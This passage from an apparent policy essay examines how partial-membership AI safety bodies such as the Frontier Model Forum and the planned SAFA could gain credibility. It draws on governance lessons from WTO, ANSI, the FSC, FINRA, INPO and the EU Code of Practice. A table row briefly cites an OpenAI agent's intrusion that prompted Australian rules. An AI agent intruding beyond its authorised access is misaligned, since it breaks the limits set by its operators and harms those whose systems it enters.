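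This is a documented effect on officials' behaviour, though not necessarily on their trust. Inspectors may have regarded the absent firms as more dangerous, or the agency may have been rewarding firms for cooperating with its own programme. The agency would have less reason to reward membership of a body that companies run themselves. AI's voluntary arrangements also lack the public invitations that made absence from 33/50 easy to interpret.

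Potoski and Prakash describe an experiment in which women were more likely to buy clothes after reading that the maker took part in a programme to reduce water pollution. The information had no effect on men or on customers of outlet stores. Similarly, an AI developer that sells mainly to banks and hospitals might lose customers by staying out of a safety body, while one with a free consumer app might not.

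### Facebook's years outside the Global Network Initiative

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and socially responsible investors. It gives internet and communications companies principles to follow when a government demands censorship or users' data, and independent assessors evaluate how the companies handle such demands. The Berkman Center, a Harvard research centre that worked on the project, listed the three companies as participants "to date" when it announced the launch. In a statement collected in the Berkman Center's *Global Network Initiative*, one supporter hoped that many more companies would join.

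Few companies joined the Global Network Initiative at first. Evoca, a voice-recording service, and Websense, a software company, joined in 2011, according to the initiative, but both were much smaller than the founders. Facebook became an observer before joining as a full member in May 2013, more than four years after the launch. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook joins Internet rights group* described the company as "under pressure to band with other Internet companies" on ethical standards, so at least some outsiders had treated its absence as a failing.

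Facebook said it joined the GNI to help draw attention to government practices that threaten the benefits of the internet. Human Rights First (2013) interpreted the decision as recognition that no company, however many users it has, can confront government threats to free expression and privacy alone. A company that held this view would join for the protection of acting with others, whether or not it had been careless before. In *Facebook Makes Human Rights Commitment* (2013), Human Rights Watch was more reserved and insisted that regulation was ultimately necessary too. Both organisations sat on the GNI's board, so they had some interest in presenting a large new member as good news.

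The Global Network Initiative (2013) had itself used a sales pitch for membership, promoting it as a way to "build global public trust in your brand". None of these statements measured whether users trusted Facebook more in June 2013 than in April. An outsider applying the original example would have raised their estimate of the chance that Facebook was careful from 30% to 70% in those two months, although its practices can hardly have changed that fast. A membership list records when a company decided to join, but the company may have spent a year or more preparing, or may have changed very little.

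The GNI also lost a member that October, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. It worried that secret government orders could prevent the companies from telling other participants what they had been forced to do. Outsiders could learn more from this departure about the GNI than about any company in it. If the law stops members from speaking freely, even honest ones cannot prove that they are keeping the rules, and an assessor may not be able to confirm it.

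### How journalists and officials have interpreted the gaps in AI

When the FMF launched in July 2023, Harrison Dupré wrote in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI* that Meta and xAI had been "left out". She thought Meta might have some grounds to complain about the snub, though xAI, which had only just started, probably did not. On this interpretation, the absences count against the founders. But the article offers no evidence that Meta had asked to join or that the founders had turned it away, and Meta became a member ten months later. Harrison Dupré's main criticism, that the FMF was mostly symbolic because no government could enforce its rules, would have applied even if both companies had been members.

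BetaKit similarly questioned how effective the Paris Call's commitments could be without broader support, "especially from the two nations leading the global AI race", the United States and China. This doubt is about results and doesn't depend on why anyone stayed out. If Google has not promised to let independent experts evaluate its models under the Call, the Call achieves less, whether Google is careless, careful or just slow to sign. The doubt is easier to defend than a judgement of Google's character, but it is still a forecast.

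Journalists also notice some absences more than others. BetaKit named Google and Meta but not xAI, Amazon or Nvidia, which had not signed either. Harrison Dupré did not mention Mistral or any Chinese developer. Lenox observed that activists who lack good information about an industry may attack a company because it is large and visible, even if its record is no worse than its competitors'. Famous companies may therefore lose the most from staying out, and an obscure developer with a dangerous model could stay out without anyone asking why.

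The absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the Accord's signatories is harder to interpret. It might count against the text if the two companies refused to sign. If nobody asked them to, outsiders can infer only which companies the White House wanted to feature.

The clearest official reaction came before SAFA had any members, when the White House reportedly dropped its draft order for a standards body after Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk opposed it. Officials seem to have treated the opposition as a reason to doubt the plan, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that they took it as a sign of carelessness. But all three men could speak to the President directly, and their influence may have mattered more than anything officials inferred about safety.

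## Governance rules that make a partial body credible

Even when outsiders cannot tell why a developer stayed out, they can look at how a body makes its decisions. The Council, which includes four of the field's ten developers, could publish its drafts, answer its critics and give independent people a vote, or the four chief executives could decide everything in private. The membership would be the same either way, but most people would take the Council more seriously in the first case. People disagree about how far good procedure can make up for missing members.

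### What fair procedure can do

In *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (2007), Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore give a hopeful account of certification programmes for products such as timber. These programmes set rules without state authority and rely on buyers to reward producers who follow them. The first firms usually join because it is profitable, and would leave if it stopped being so. But if support grows, a programme may gain what Bernstein and Cashore call political legitimacy, where companies and campaigners treat it as the proper place to settle their disputes and accept decisions that go against them.

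On this account, the programme can still succeed if it starts with few members. It has to give members and outside observers reasons to accept decisions they dislike, such as a fair hearing.

Julia Black was more cautious in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008), which is about fields where public and private regulators share the work. People judge these regulators by different standards, such as whether they follow the law and their own rules, and whether they are just, democratic and effective. A step that satisfies one audience can alienate another. If the Council opened its meetings to please campaigners, its members might stop telling one another about weaknesses in their models, and safety researchers would lose what they valued most about it.

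A fair procedure does not bind people who never accepted it. If a chess club votes fairly to ban phones, the ban does not apply to people outside the club. Likewise, a fair vote by the Council does not bind Firm E, which declined to join.

A fair hearing weakens some of E's complaints. If the Council asked for E's opinion and replied to it, E cannot object that it wasn't consulted. A legislature considering the rule will also know that the people who wrote it heard E's arguments. But E may still disagree with the rule after being heard. If E sends twelve pages of objections and the Council then lists it among the "organisations consulted", a hurried reader may conclude that E approved.

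### Tests that standards bodies already use

Other industries have argued about fair procedure for decades, and some of the results are precise enough to apply to AI.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The treaty does not list the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the responsible committee of WTO members agreed on six principles for developing such standards:

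- Transparency: the body publishes its plans and drafts, and leaves enough time for written comments.
- Openness: relevant bodies from every WTO member can join without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and it tries to reconcile opposing arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard answers a real need of regulators or markets and does not distort competition.
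- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies.
- The development dimension: developing countries get a real chance to take part.

Weiss (2016) took the principles to mean that a standard is international because of the process used to develop it, rather than the name of the body behind it. By that reasoning, including "Authority" in SAFA's planned title would not make its standards international.

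The openness principle decided part of a trade dispute in 2012. Mexico had challenged American rules for labeling tuna "dolphin-safe" and argued that the United States should have used the definition from a regional dolphin conservation agreement. New countries could join that agreement only if its existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the WTO's Appellate Body was not persuaded and held that the definition was not an international standard.

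An AI body that admits members only by invitation would have the same weakness, even if it intended to invite everyone who asked. But the WTO principles are about openness to countries, so a body could welcome standards institutes from every country and still hear mainly from two large companies.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) pays more attention to which interests are represented. It is a private non-profit that accredits organisations to write voluntary standards in the United States. These organisations must follow its Essential Requirements, and the 2025 edition is still in effect, according to ANSI (2026). Anyone whom a standard would directly and materially affect may take part. Fees must not create an undue barrier, and a vote may not depend on belonging to any organisation. The accredited organisation must consider objections and offer an appeal to people who think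 it broke its own procedures. If they are still dissatisfied, they can take a procedural complaint to ANSI, so the organisation doesn't make the final decision on complaints against itself.

ANSI also requires balance, which means that no single interest group may dominate decisions. It sorts participants into categories such as producers, users and people with a general interest. Usually, no category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard, or a majority on a committee that writes any other standard.

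Suppose the Council gave its testing rule to a committee of twelve. Developers could fill at most four seats. ANSI gives approval by two-thirds of those voting as one example of consensus, which would require eight votes if all twelve members voted. Four developers would need at least four other members to pass a rule, and the other eight could pass one over the developers' objections.

Recruiting the six missing developers would widen the Council's coverage but would not help it meet this requirement for balance. Ten developers voting alone would dominate a safety committee as thoroughly as four.

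Balance is also easier to require than to define. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found no generally accepted definition, and sometimes dramatic differences in how organisations apply the idea. A Council committee with four "user" seats would have four users on paper whether the Council filled those seats with banks and hospitals that bear the consequences of using the models or with cloud companies that make most of their money from the Council's own members.

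ISEAL, an association of organisations that run sustainability schemes, has a code that covers how a scheme writes its rules, checks compliance, measures its results and controls what people claim about them. The code took effect in March 2024, and a version with only minor changes followed in September 2025.

Several of ISEAL's clauses would help a body with missing members. A scheme's owner must record who sits on each decision-making body and how they are chosen. It must have policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblower protection. It must also assess what harm the scheme could do by accident and consult the people who might suffer it. SAFA, for example, would have to ask open-weight developers whether a test might shut them out of the market. ISEAL's principles also require a scheme's public claims to reflect its scope accurately, which neither the WTO nor ANSI states so directly.

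None of these texts was written for AI developers, and SAFA has no duty to follow them. The ISEAL code is for schemes that set standards, check performance and allow claims about the results. SAFA would do all three if it carried out its plans. The FMF mainly publishes guidance and passes on information, so it would have no use for some of the code's requirements.

### How the Forest Stewardship Council weighs votes

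The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber and paper from responsibly managed forests, divides its members' voting power equally among environmental, social and economic chambers. Timber companies and retailers sit in the economic chamber. Each chamber's vote is split equally between a northern and a southern half, roughly richer and poorer countries, so each of the six groups has one-sixth of the total vote, however many members it has.

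Suppose 200 northern companies and 40 southern social organisations attend. Each group still has 16.7% of the vote, so one company has about 0.08% and one social organisation about 0.42%, or five times as much. Recruiting another 200 northern companies would halve each northern company's weight without increasing the group's share.

A motion also needs a majority in every chamber, so neither the companies nor the environmental and social members can impose a logging rule on the other side. This requirement would have made it much harder for the steel producers who packed a standards meeting in the *Allied Tube* case to pass a rule of their own. But they wanted to block a proposal, and a majority in the economic chamber would have been enough to do that. Giving each chamber a veto therefore protects well against bad new rules but can also keep bad existing rules in place.

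A body can choose how to weight its members' votes. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) at first gave economic interests a quarter of the vote and everyone else three-quarters, then moved to three equal chambers a few years later. Equal weights have not satisfied everyone either. Greenpeace International, a supporter since the FSC's early days, gave up its membership in 2018 because it thought the certificates no longer protected forests reliably in some regions. Companies that do not like sharing power can also set up their own programme, as the American timber industry did.

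An AI body could have one chamber for developers, one for organisations that use their models, and one for public-interest groups and independent researchers. It could divide the developers' chamber between companies that keep their models closed and companies that publish the weights. Three closed developers would then have no more influence than one open-weight developer, which might answer part of Meta's complaint about rules written by its rivals.

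The difficult case is when no open-weight developer joins, leaving half the votes with no one to cast them. The body could give those votes to the closed developers, but that would reward them for failing to attract anyone from the other group. It could count those votes against every proposal, but that would give the developers who stayed out a veto. Or it could leave the votes out of the count and state on each rule that no open-weight developer approved it. This last option seems best because it lets the body pass rules while making clear who approved them.

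### Rules for a body with missing members

A voting system covers only the people who vote. A partial body needs other rules to deal with those who don't and to stop its few members from having too much power over it.

Whenever the Council publishes guidance, it could name the members that agreed and say which leading developers it asked and which it didn't. This is the easiest rule to adopt, since it adds only one paragraph, and it prevents the agreement of four firms from being presented as "industry consensus". It would also have improved the FMF's 2025 brief on biological thresholds, which claimed such a consensus.

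If a body publishes its admission criteria, gives written reasons for refusals, and allows appeals to someone who does not work for a member, its founders cannot choose which of their competitors look responsible. These rules also make absences easier to interpret. If xAI could apply and the body would have to explain a rejection, but xAI never applied, it would probably be staying out by choice. A rejected company may not want its rejection made public, so the body could publish only the number of refusals and let each applicant decide whether to disclose more.

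Non-members also need a right to comment on drafts and receive a written answer. Four firms with closed models could easily write a rule that, unintentionally, an open-weight developer cannot follow. A comment period is an easy way to discover this before the rule takes effect. However, a developer that can influence the rules from outside has one less reason to join. Reserving votes for members preserves some advantage to joining.

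#### Directors and money

Independent directors are meant to prevent the members from softening a rule as soon as it blocks one of their releases. Hassabis wanted them to hold a majority on his board. But a majority is of little use if the companies choose the directors, set their pay and can decline to renew their terms. The directors also depend on the companies for information, and even a completely independent director, such as a retired judge, may be unable to tell whether a virology test is any good.

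The candidates SAFA's planners have considered show how hard it is to find people who are both expert and independent. According to 李, those considered for chief executive and chair included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 wrote that nobody had formally contacted some of the people on the list.

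Few people know as much about testing models as Barnes and Christiano, so either could be an excellent adviser. But a director of OpenAI's foundation would not count as independent under most definitions. And if SAFA certifies evaluators, METR might seek a certificate from a body that its chief executive advises. Advisers can manage such conflicts by declaring them and leaving the room, but a board whose independence is supposed to reassure Meta would need members who don't have them.

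Funding gives members a less visible form of control. Suppose SAFA's three founders pay equal shares, and its testers find that one founder's new model is dangerous. That founder could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget. If ten members paid equal shares, each could withdraw only a tenth. A partial body is therefore more exposed to pressure from its members than a complete one, and needs stronger protection.

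Members could commit their money for several years, as the FMF requires, or put it in a fund they cannot withdraw from. In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) promised $130 million to an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, so it could not cut off the board's money after a ruling it disliked. But the trust's money runs down. Meta added $150 million in 2022, and a company regains some influence each time it decides whether to refill such a fund. Staggering the payments so that no two large members renew in the same year would help a little.

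#### Dissent, audit and expulsion

Members who lose a vote should be able to publish their reasons. The board that writes American accounting standards names the members who voted against a standard and prints their objections. This prevents a narrow decision from looking unanimous and gives dissatisfied members an alternative to resigning. Published dissents would have let readers see which Partnership on AI papers Access Now opposed, though they would not have given it more influence there. Companies may dislike the rule because courts and regulators can also read the dissents.

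With an outside audit, a company can't join, announce its membership and then change nothing. Outside certification had disappointing results in Responsible Care, which is a reason to have the auditor repeat some of a company's tests, not just confirm that it has a testing procedure.

If SAFA certifies auditors as planned, its founders would run the body that decides who may be an auditor and would also be among the auditors' largest clients. An auditor that was strict with OpenAI might then worry about losing its certificate. SAFA could avoid this by leaving certification to a separate organisation, or at least to a panel that excludes its founders.

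Expulsion deals with members that fail the audit. Lenox and Nash found that explicit penalties kept trade programmes from filling up with the worst performers. But the smaller the body, the harder it is to expel anyone. If SAFA expelled one of its three founders, it would lose a third of its members and perhaps a third of its money, and all three companies would know this. The two remaining founders would also be passing judgment on a direct competitor, which the competitor would resent and which could raise antitrust concerns.

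Smaller penalties are more credible. SAFA could publish the finding, suspend the member's vote and bar it from using SAFA's name in advertising, with the decision made by a panel that includes no member companies. The FSC went further in 2007, when it cut ties with Asia Pulp & Paper, a very large producer, over concerns about destructive forestry. An expelled company can still sell its products, but expulsion protects the body's reputation and therefore the value of membership to everyone else.

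Each of these rules also makes joining less attractive to some companies. A company that would have joined a friendly forum may refuse one with auditors, published dissents and a panel that can suspend it, so a body with better rules could end up with fewer members. That may be acceptable if the lost members would have ignored the safety standard anyway, but it is a real loss if they would have followed it.

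### Whether people care about procedure

Scharpf treated input and output as separate sources of legitimacy. Researchers have since tried to find out which of the two moves opinion.

For *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran a survey experiment on population samples in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied the qualities that people read about in international organisations dealing with the economy, security and climate change. Some qualities concerned procedure, such as whether an organisation lets affected people take part or uses experts. Others concerned performance, such as whether it solves the problem or shares the benefits fairly.

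Both kinds of quality, whether they concerned democracy, technical competence or fairness, affected how legitimate people thought the organisations were. The range of qualities that mattered was widest for economic organisations, narrower for security and narrowest for climate. Dellmuth and colleagues concluded that legitimacy should not be reduced to any single quality.

If this carries over to AI, SAFA would need both useful tests and an open process, because neither would make up for the lack of the other. It may not carry over very well, because the organisations in the experiment belong to governments, and people may expect less democracy from a club of companies or trust it less from the start. Respondents were also shown the procedures as part of the experiment. Hardly anyone reads the bylaws of a standards body, so the public will mostly hear about SAFA's procedures from journalists,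 campaigners and disgruntled members.

Other experiments are less encouraging about people who lose from a decision. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, 2019) reported many experiments, some with invented scenarios and some in real settings. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the decision mattered far more.

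Meta is therefore unlikely to accept a 30-day review just because an impartial board voted for it. Good procedure is more likely to persuade officials and customers, who lose much less from the delay. Even for these groups, the experiments measure only what people believe. A body could adopt good rules, gain the public's trust and still ignore its independent directors. It would then have more sociological legitimacy than it deserved and, if Malhotra's findings on voluntary programmes apply, might also weaken the demand for a law.

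### The FMF and SAFA against these rules

The table below applies the rules to the FMF and to what is known of SAFA. "Undisclosed" means that the FMF's governance and membership pages, or the press reports about SAFA, do not include the information, though a private rule may exist.

| Rule | FMF | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims limited to members | Partly: some guidance speaks for member firms, some for "industry" | Undisclosed |
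| Published admission criteria | Yes | Undecided |
| Appeal against rejection | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Comment rights for non-members | Undisclosed; outside experts joined some working groups | Undisclosed |
| Balance of interests | No: representatives of member firms make up the board | Undisclosed |
| Independent directors | None mentioned | Undisclosed; outsiders considered for senior posts |
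| Funding that no firm can withdraw at will | Partly: members commit for at least three years | Undisclosed |
| Published dissents | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Outside audit of members | Undisclosed; applicants must show support for third-party evaluations | Certification of auditors planned; whether members must hire one is undisclosed |
| Expulsion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is open about who controls it. Its *Our mission* describes an operating board of representatives from member organisations, an executive director (Chris Meserole) and funding from members' fees. The FMF is registered under a section of the American tax code for trade associations and similar groups, and it does not lobby. Trade associations normally belong to their members, so this arrangement is not improper, but it means that no board member is responsible for representing anyone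 outside the membership.

The FMF's founders promised an advisory board at launch, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* repeated the promise later in 2023, but the FMF's own account of its governance still did not mention one in September 2026. An advisory board cannot outvote anybody, so losing it matters less than losing an independent director would. But it was the only part of the original design that gave outsiders a regular role.

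The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has improved its admission rule. It now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if the model outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Read literally, the 2023 wording excluded every existing model. Under the new wording, a developer less than a year behind the leaders should qualify on capability, and the leaders' unreleased models do not raise the threshold. The FMF says it chose a wide definition to include more of the firms that could contribute. An outsider could roughly check whether a developer qualifies by comparing benchmark scores, although the FMF can still choose which benchmarks to use.

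How much these gaps matter depends on what the FMF does. Its first mandate is to identify best practices and "support standards development", which is a more modest job than issuing standards. Six companies don't need a balanced board to warn one another about a newly discovered weakness, but they do need one if they tell other developers which safety measures to adopt. For now, the FMF could remove much of the difficulty by using the word "industry" more carefully and appointing the advisory board it promised.

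SAFA will need more governance rules than the FMF because, as 李 describes it, it is meant to have more power to act and to be directly involved in testing and evaluation. It would also set the benchmarks that determine whose models need evaluating, and these would eventually apply to companies that had no part in writing them. Some people in the industry told The Information that this could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for open-weight developers to take part in setting standards. One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries by creating a new mechanism.

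The plan would be easier to defend if SAFA only set benchmarks for the three companies' existing commitments, which ETV Bharat described as its main role. It would then only be telling three firms how to keep their own promises, and would not need anyone else's permission. However, the proposed name suggests that SAFA is meant to do more than this.

Nearly every entry in SAFA's column is blank because its founders had settled so little by September. The missing rules are easiest to set now, because a company that already has a vote will rarely agree to a smaller one.

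FINRA, the reported model for SAFA, is a useful example. Its board must have more public members than industry members, and a broker it disciplines can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, to review the decision. SAFA's founders could adopt the first rule without legislation. The second would require someone outside the industry with the power to overrule them, and an independent arbitrator could fill that role if the government will not.

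## How law, insurers and customers bring in the firms that stay out

Good rules may persuade officials to trust a body that only some developers have joined, but the others can still release models on their own terms. In the original calculation for the Council, a developer loses 0.7 by joining. If it lost slightly more than that by staying out, all ten developers would join and the total gain would rise from 8 to 20. The Council cannot impose that loss because it has no power over non-members, but a legislature, an insurer or a large customer might be able to.

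### How the law makes brokers join FINRA

American brokers join FINRA because they could do very little business otherwise. The legal duty works in steps:

1. A firm that wants to trade securities applies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
2. The SEC's approval has no effect until the firm joins a registered securities association, according to Justia's copy of the statute. A firm that trades only on an exchange can join that exchange instead.
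3. FINRA is the only general association of this kind, as the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023) explains, so most firms have to join it.
4. FINRA's rules then apply to the firm. FINRA is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC can approve, edit or veto its rules, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out.
5. A member that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC.

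The law also limits FINRA's choice of members. The rules of an association like FINRA must generally let any registered broker join, and must give members fair representation in choosing its directors, according to Pocket Law's copy of the statute. If an association could reject anyone it liked, it would be deciding who may work as a broker. If Congress required AI developers to join a safety body, that body could hardly keep an admission test as vague as "strong commitment" to safety.

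Even a legal duty to join can leave gaps. The SEC long exempted some exchange members that traded only with their own money from joining FINRA, since at first they did little business away from their own exchange. Trading then became automated, and some exempt firms grew into large high-speed traders that traded on many markets. FINRA's members had to report their trades in US government bonds, but exempt firms did not, so a trade between two exempt firms could go unreported. The SEC first proposed to narrow the exemption in 2015 and did so in 2023, over objections that FINRA's oversight was unnecessary and membership too expensive. An exemption for small AI developers could go out of date much faster.

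A Lawfare article lists the key features of a supervised self-regulator as mandatory membership, industry funding, and a government agency that can direct or veto the self-regulator's actions. Congress has used this model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. SAFA's founders plan for it to have only the industry funding. Meta could therefore refuse to join SAFA and still release models, whereas a broker that refuses to join FINRA loses most of its business. Another Lawfare article notes that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also lacks compulsory membership and government oversight.

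The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulator until 1983, and argues that an AI body could likewise begin voluntarily and learn what works. The point about timing is fair, but FINRA's predecessor was founded under a federal statute in the 1930s and the SEC supervised it from the beginning, while SAFA would start without a statute or federal supervision.

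A scheme that starts as voluntary may also stay that way. In early September the White House was reportedly considering two models, a body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, described a pattern in which proposals for binding review became voluntary after contact with industry. The White House Accord, which followed within weeks, fits that pattern.

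### Why every nuclear operator joined

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Every utility that ran a nuclear plant joined, although no law required it. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they joined because another accident could turn the public and the government against all nuclear plants, so each utility's future depended on how carefully the others ran theirs.

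INPO sends inspectors to members' plants, grades each plant and reports to the utility's senior executives. According to Rees, INPO's president also showed the grades to chief executives at a yearly meeting, where a poor grade was embarrassing. But inspections and embarrassment were not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a history of the case to the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Pate's chronology includes these events:

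- **December 1984:** Inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and told the company's two top executives.
- **December 1985:** INPO gave the plant its lowest grade, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low".
- **April 1986:** A small team returned to check progress, and Pate met the two executives privately.
- **October 1986:** The plant had improved slightly and moved up one grade.
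- **March 1987:** The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty.
- **September 1987:** INPO gave the plant its lowest grade again.

The sleeping was widespread and had gone on for some time, and shift supervisors knew about it, according to NRC testimony (1988). INPO had warned about poor standards for more than two years, but the NRC learned about the sleeping from General Electric engineers contracted to work at the plant. They had told the company's managers first, without success.

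In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior management for it. He asked the company to send copies to the plant's other owners, the NRC's senior managers and the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer already received INPO's evaluations of the company's plants as a condition of cover. Within months, the company's chairman and president had both left.

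INPO's private criticism did not change the company's leadership while the plant was running. The leadership changed after the regulator had closed the plant and INPO had taken its criticism to the board, the insurer and the co-owners. This one case cannot show how much each pressure mattered, but it gives little support to the idea that peers alone can discipline a stubborn member. The company had belonged to INPO throughout, so getting every operator to join had not solved the problem either.

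Liability insurance gave utilities another reason to care about one another's plants, because even a careful utility could have to help pay for an accident at another's plant. As the NRC described the system in the 1980s, private insurance covered the first $160 million of damage from a nuclear accident. If the damage was greater, the operators of all large commercial reactors had to contribute, up to a combined total of $700 million.

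AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO, but not the ones that gave it the most leverage:

| Condition | American nuclear power in the 1980s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few operators | Several dozen utilities, all with federal licences | About ten leading developers, with others catching up and no American licence |
| One firm's accident harms the rest | Yes | Partly; an OpenAI agent's intrusion led Australia to plan rules for all frontier developers |
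| Little competition | Yes; most utilities had local monopolies | No |
| A regulator that can stop operations | Yes | Yes in the European market; only improvised measures in the United States |
| Insurance tied to inspections | Yes | No common scheme |
| Agreement on what bad practice looks like | Often; nobody defended sleeping operators | Much less; developers dispute which tests measure danger |

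Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. A utility in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania run its reactor better. But if xAI's engineers inspected an unreleased OpenAI model, they could learn how to copy its best features. Independent inspectors would reduce that problem but lack the shared experience that gave INPO's teams some of their authority.

A legislature could create the missing insurance link by requiring every frontier developer to carry liability insurance and to pay into a common fund after any catastrophe whose damages exceeded the cover. OpenAI and xAI, for example, would then each have a financial reason to want the other inspected. Insurers could also charge less to developers that accepted inspections, so those that stayed out would pay higher premiums every year, even without an accident.

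Setting those prices would be difficult because insurers have little experience of large AI losses, and a premium based on guesswork might reward a developer for paperwork rather than safety. Insurers would also need to know who pays when someone else removes the safeguards from a copy of an open-weight model. If the original developer always pays, publishing weights may become uninsurable, and Zuckerberg would see that as insurers enforcing the closed developers' view of safety.

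### The European default for firms that do not sign

The European Union lets developers refuse its Code of Practice, but those that do still have to obey the AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission will concentrate on whether the signatory keeps to it. A developer that does not sign has to:

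- show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act
- report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- explain why they are sufficient, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's measures

A firm that stays out may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Staying out therefore mostly means providing more evidence and facing closer scrutiny, rather than a ban.

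The same approach applies to a developer that accepts only part of the Code. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories and says that xAI, a partial signatory, must show in another way that it complies on transparency and copyright. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but the Act's requirements still apply to it.

The policy institute interface (2025) argues that the Code, unlike the Seoul commitments, gets its significance from its connection to enforceable law. That connection became stronger on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

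The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, and the recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

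Signing the Code does not exempt a company from the Commission's questions. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more details about their recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

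The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that the "voluntary" Code could create a two-tier system, in which signatories got time to adjust and other developers got none. The complaint has some force, because a developer that hasn't signed may comply fully with the Act and still spend more on proving it. But the Commission could not fine any model developer before August 2026, whether or not it had signed, so signatories' advantage in the first year was smaller than the criticism suggests. Officials also have good reason to ask more questions when they have to check unfamiliar measures.

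The default has not brought everyone into the Code. Of the ten leading developers counted earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in full and xAI signed in part. Meta, which objected that the Code went beyond the Act, still has not signed, and neither have the four Chinese developers. Coverage by the original measure is therefore four out of ten, the same as the FMF's. Meta's absence from the Code matters less than its absence from SAFA would, because the Act applies to Meta's models in Europe anyway.

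How much the law constrains developers that stay out depends on enforcement. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers urged European leaders to follow the requests for information with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also worried that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer by late November. Developers may not be able to avoid fines by waiting, though. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that draft rules would allow several kinds of investigative step to restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

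Copying this arrangement for SAFA would be risky. Independent experts drafted the European Code, and officials assessed it before developers could rely on it. If an American law accepted SAFA's standards as proof of compliance and required a gap analysis from everyone else, Meta could stay out of SAFA but would still have to compare its safety work with standards written by its rivals, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A legislature could reduce this risk by accepting several standards, or by having an agency approve each one after a public hearing.

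### Audit laws that ignore membership

American states have begun to regulate AI developers whether or not they belong to a voluntary safety body. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, resembles the laws in California and New York but adds an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

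The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains more detail, though the final law may differ. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, the same deadline as the imaginary Council's.

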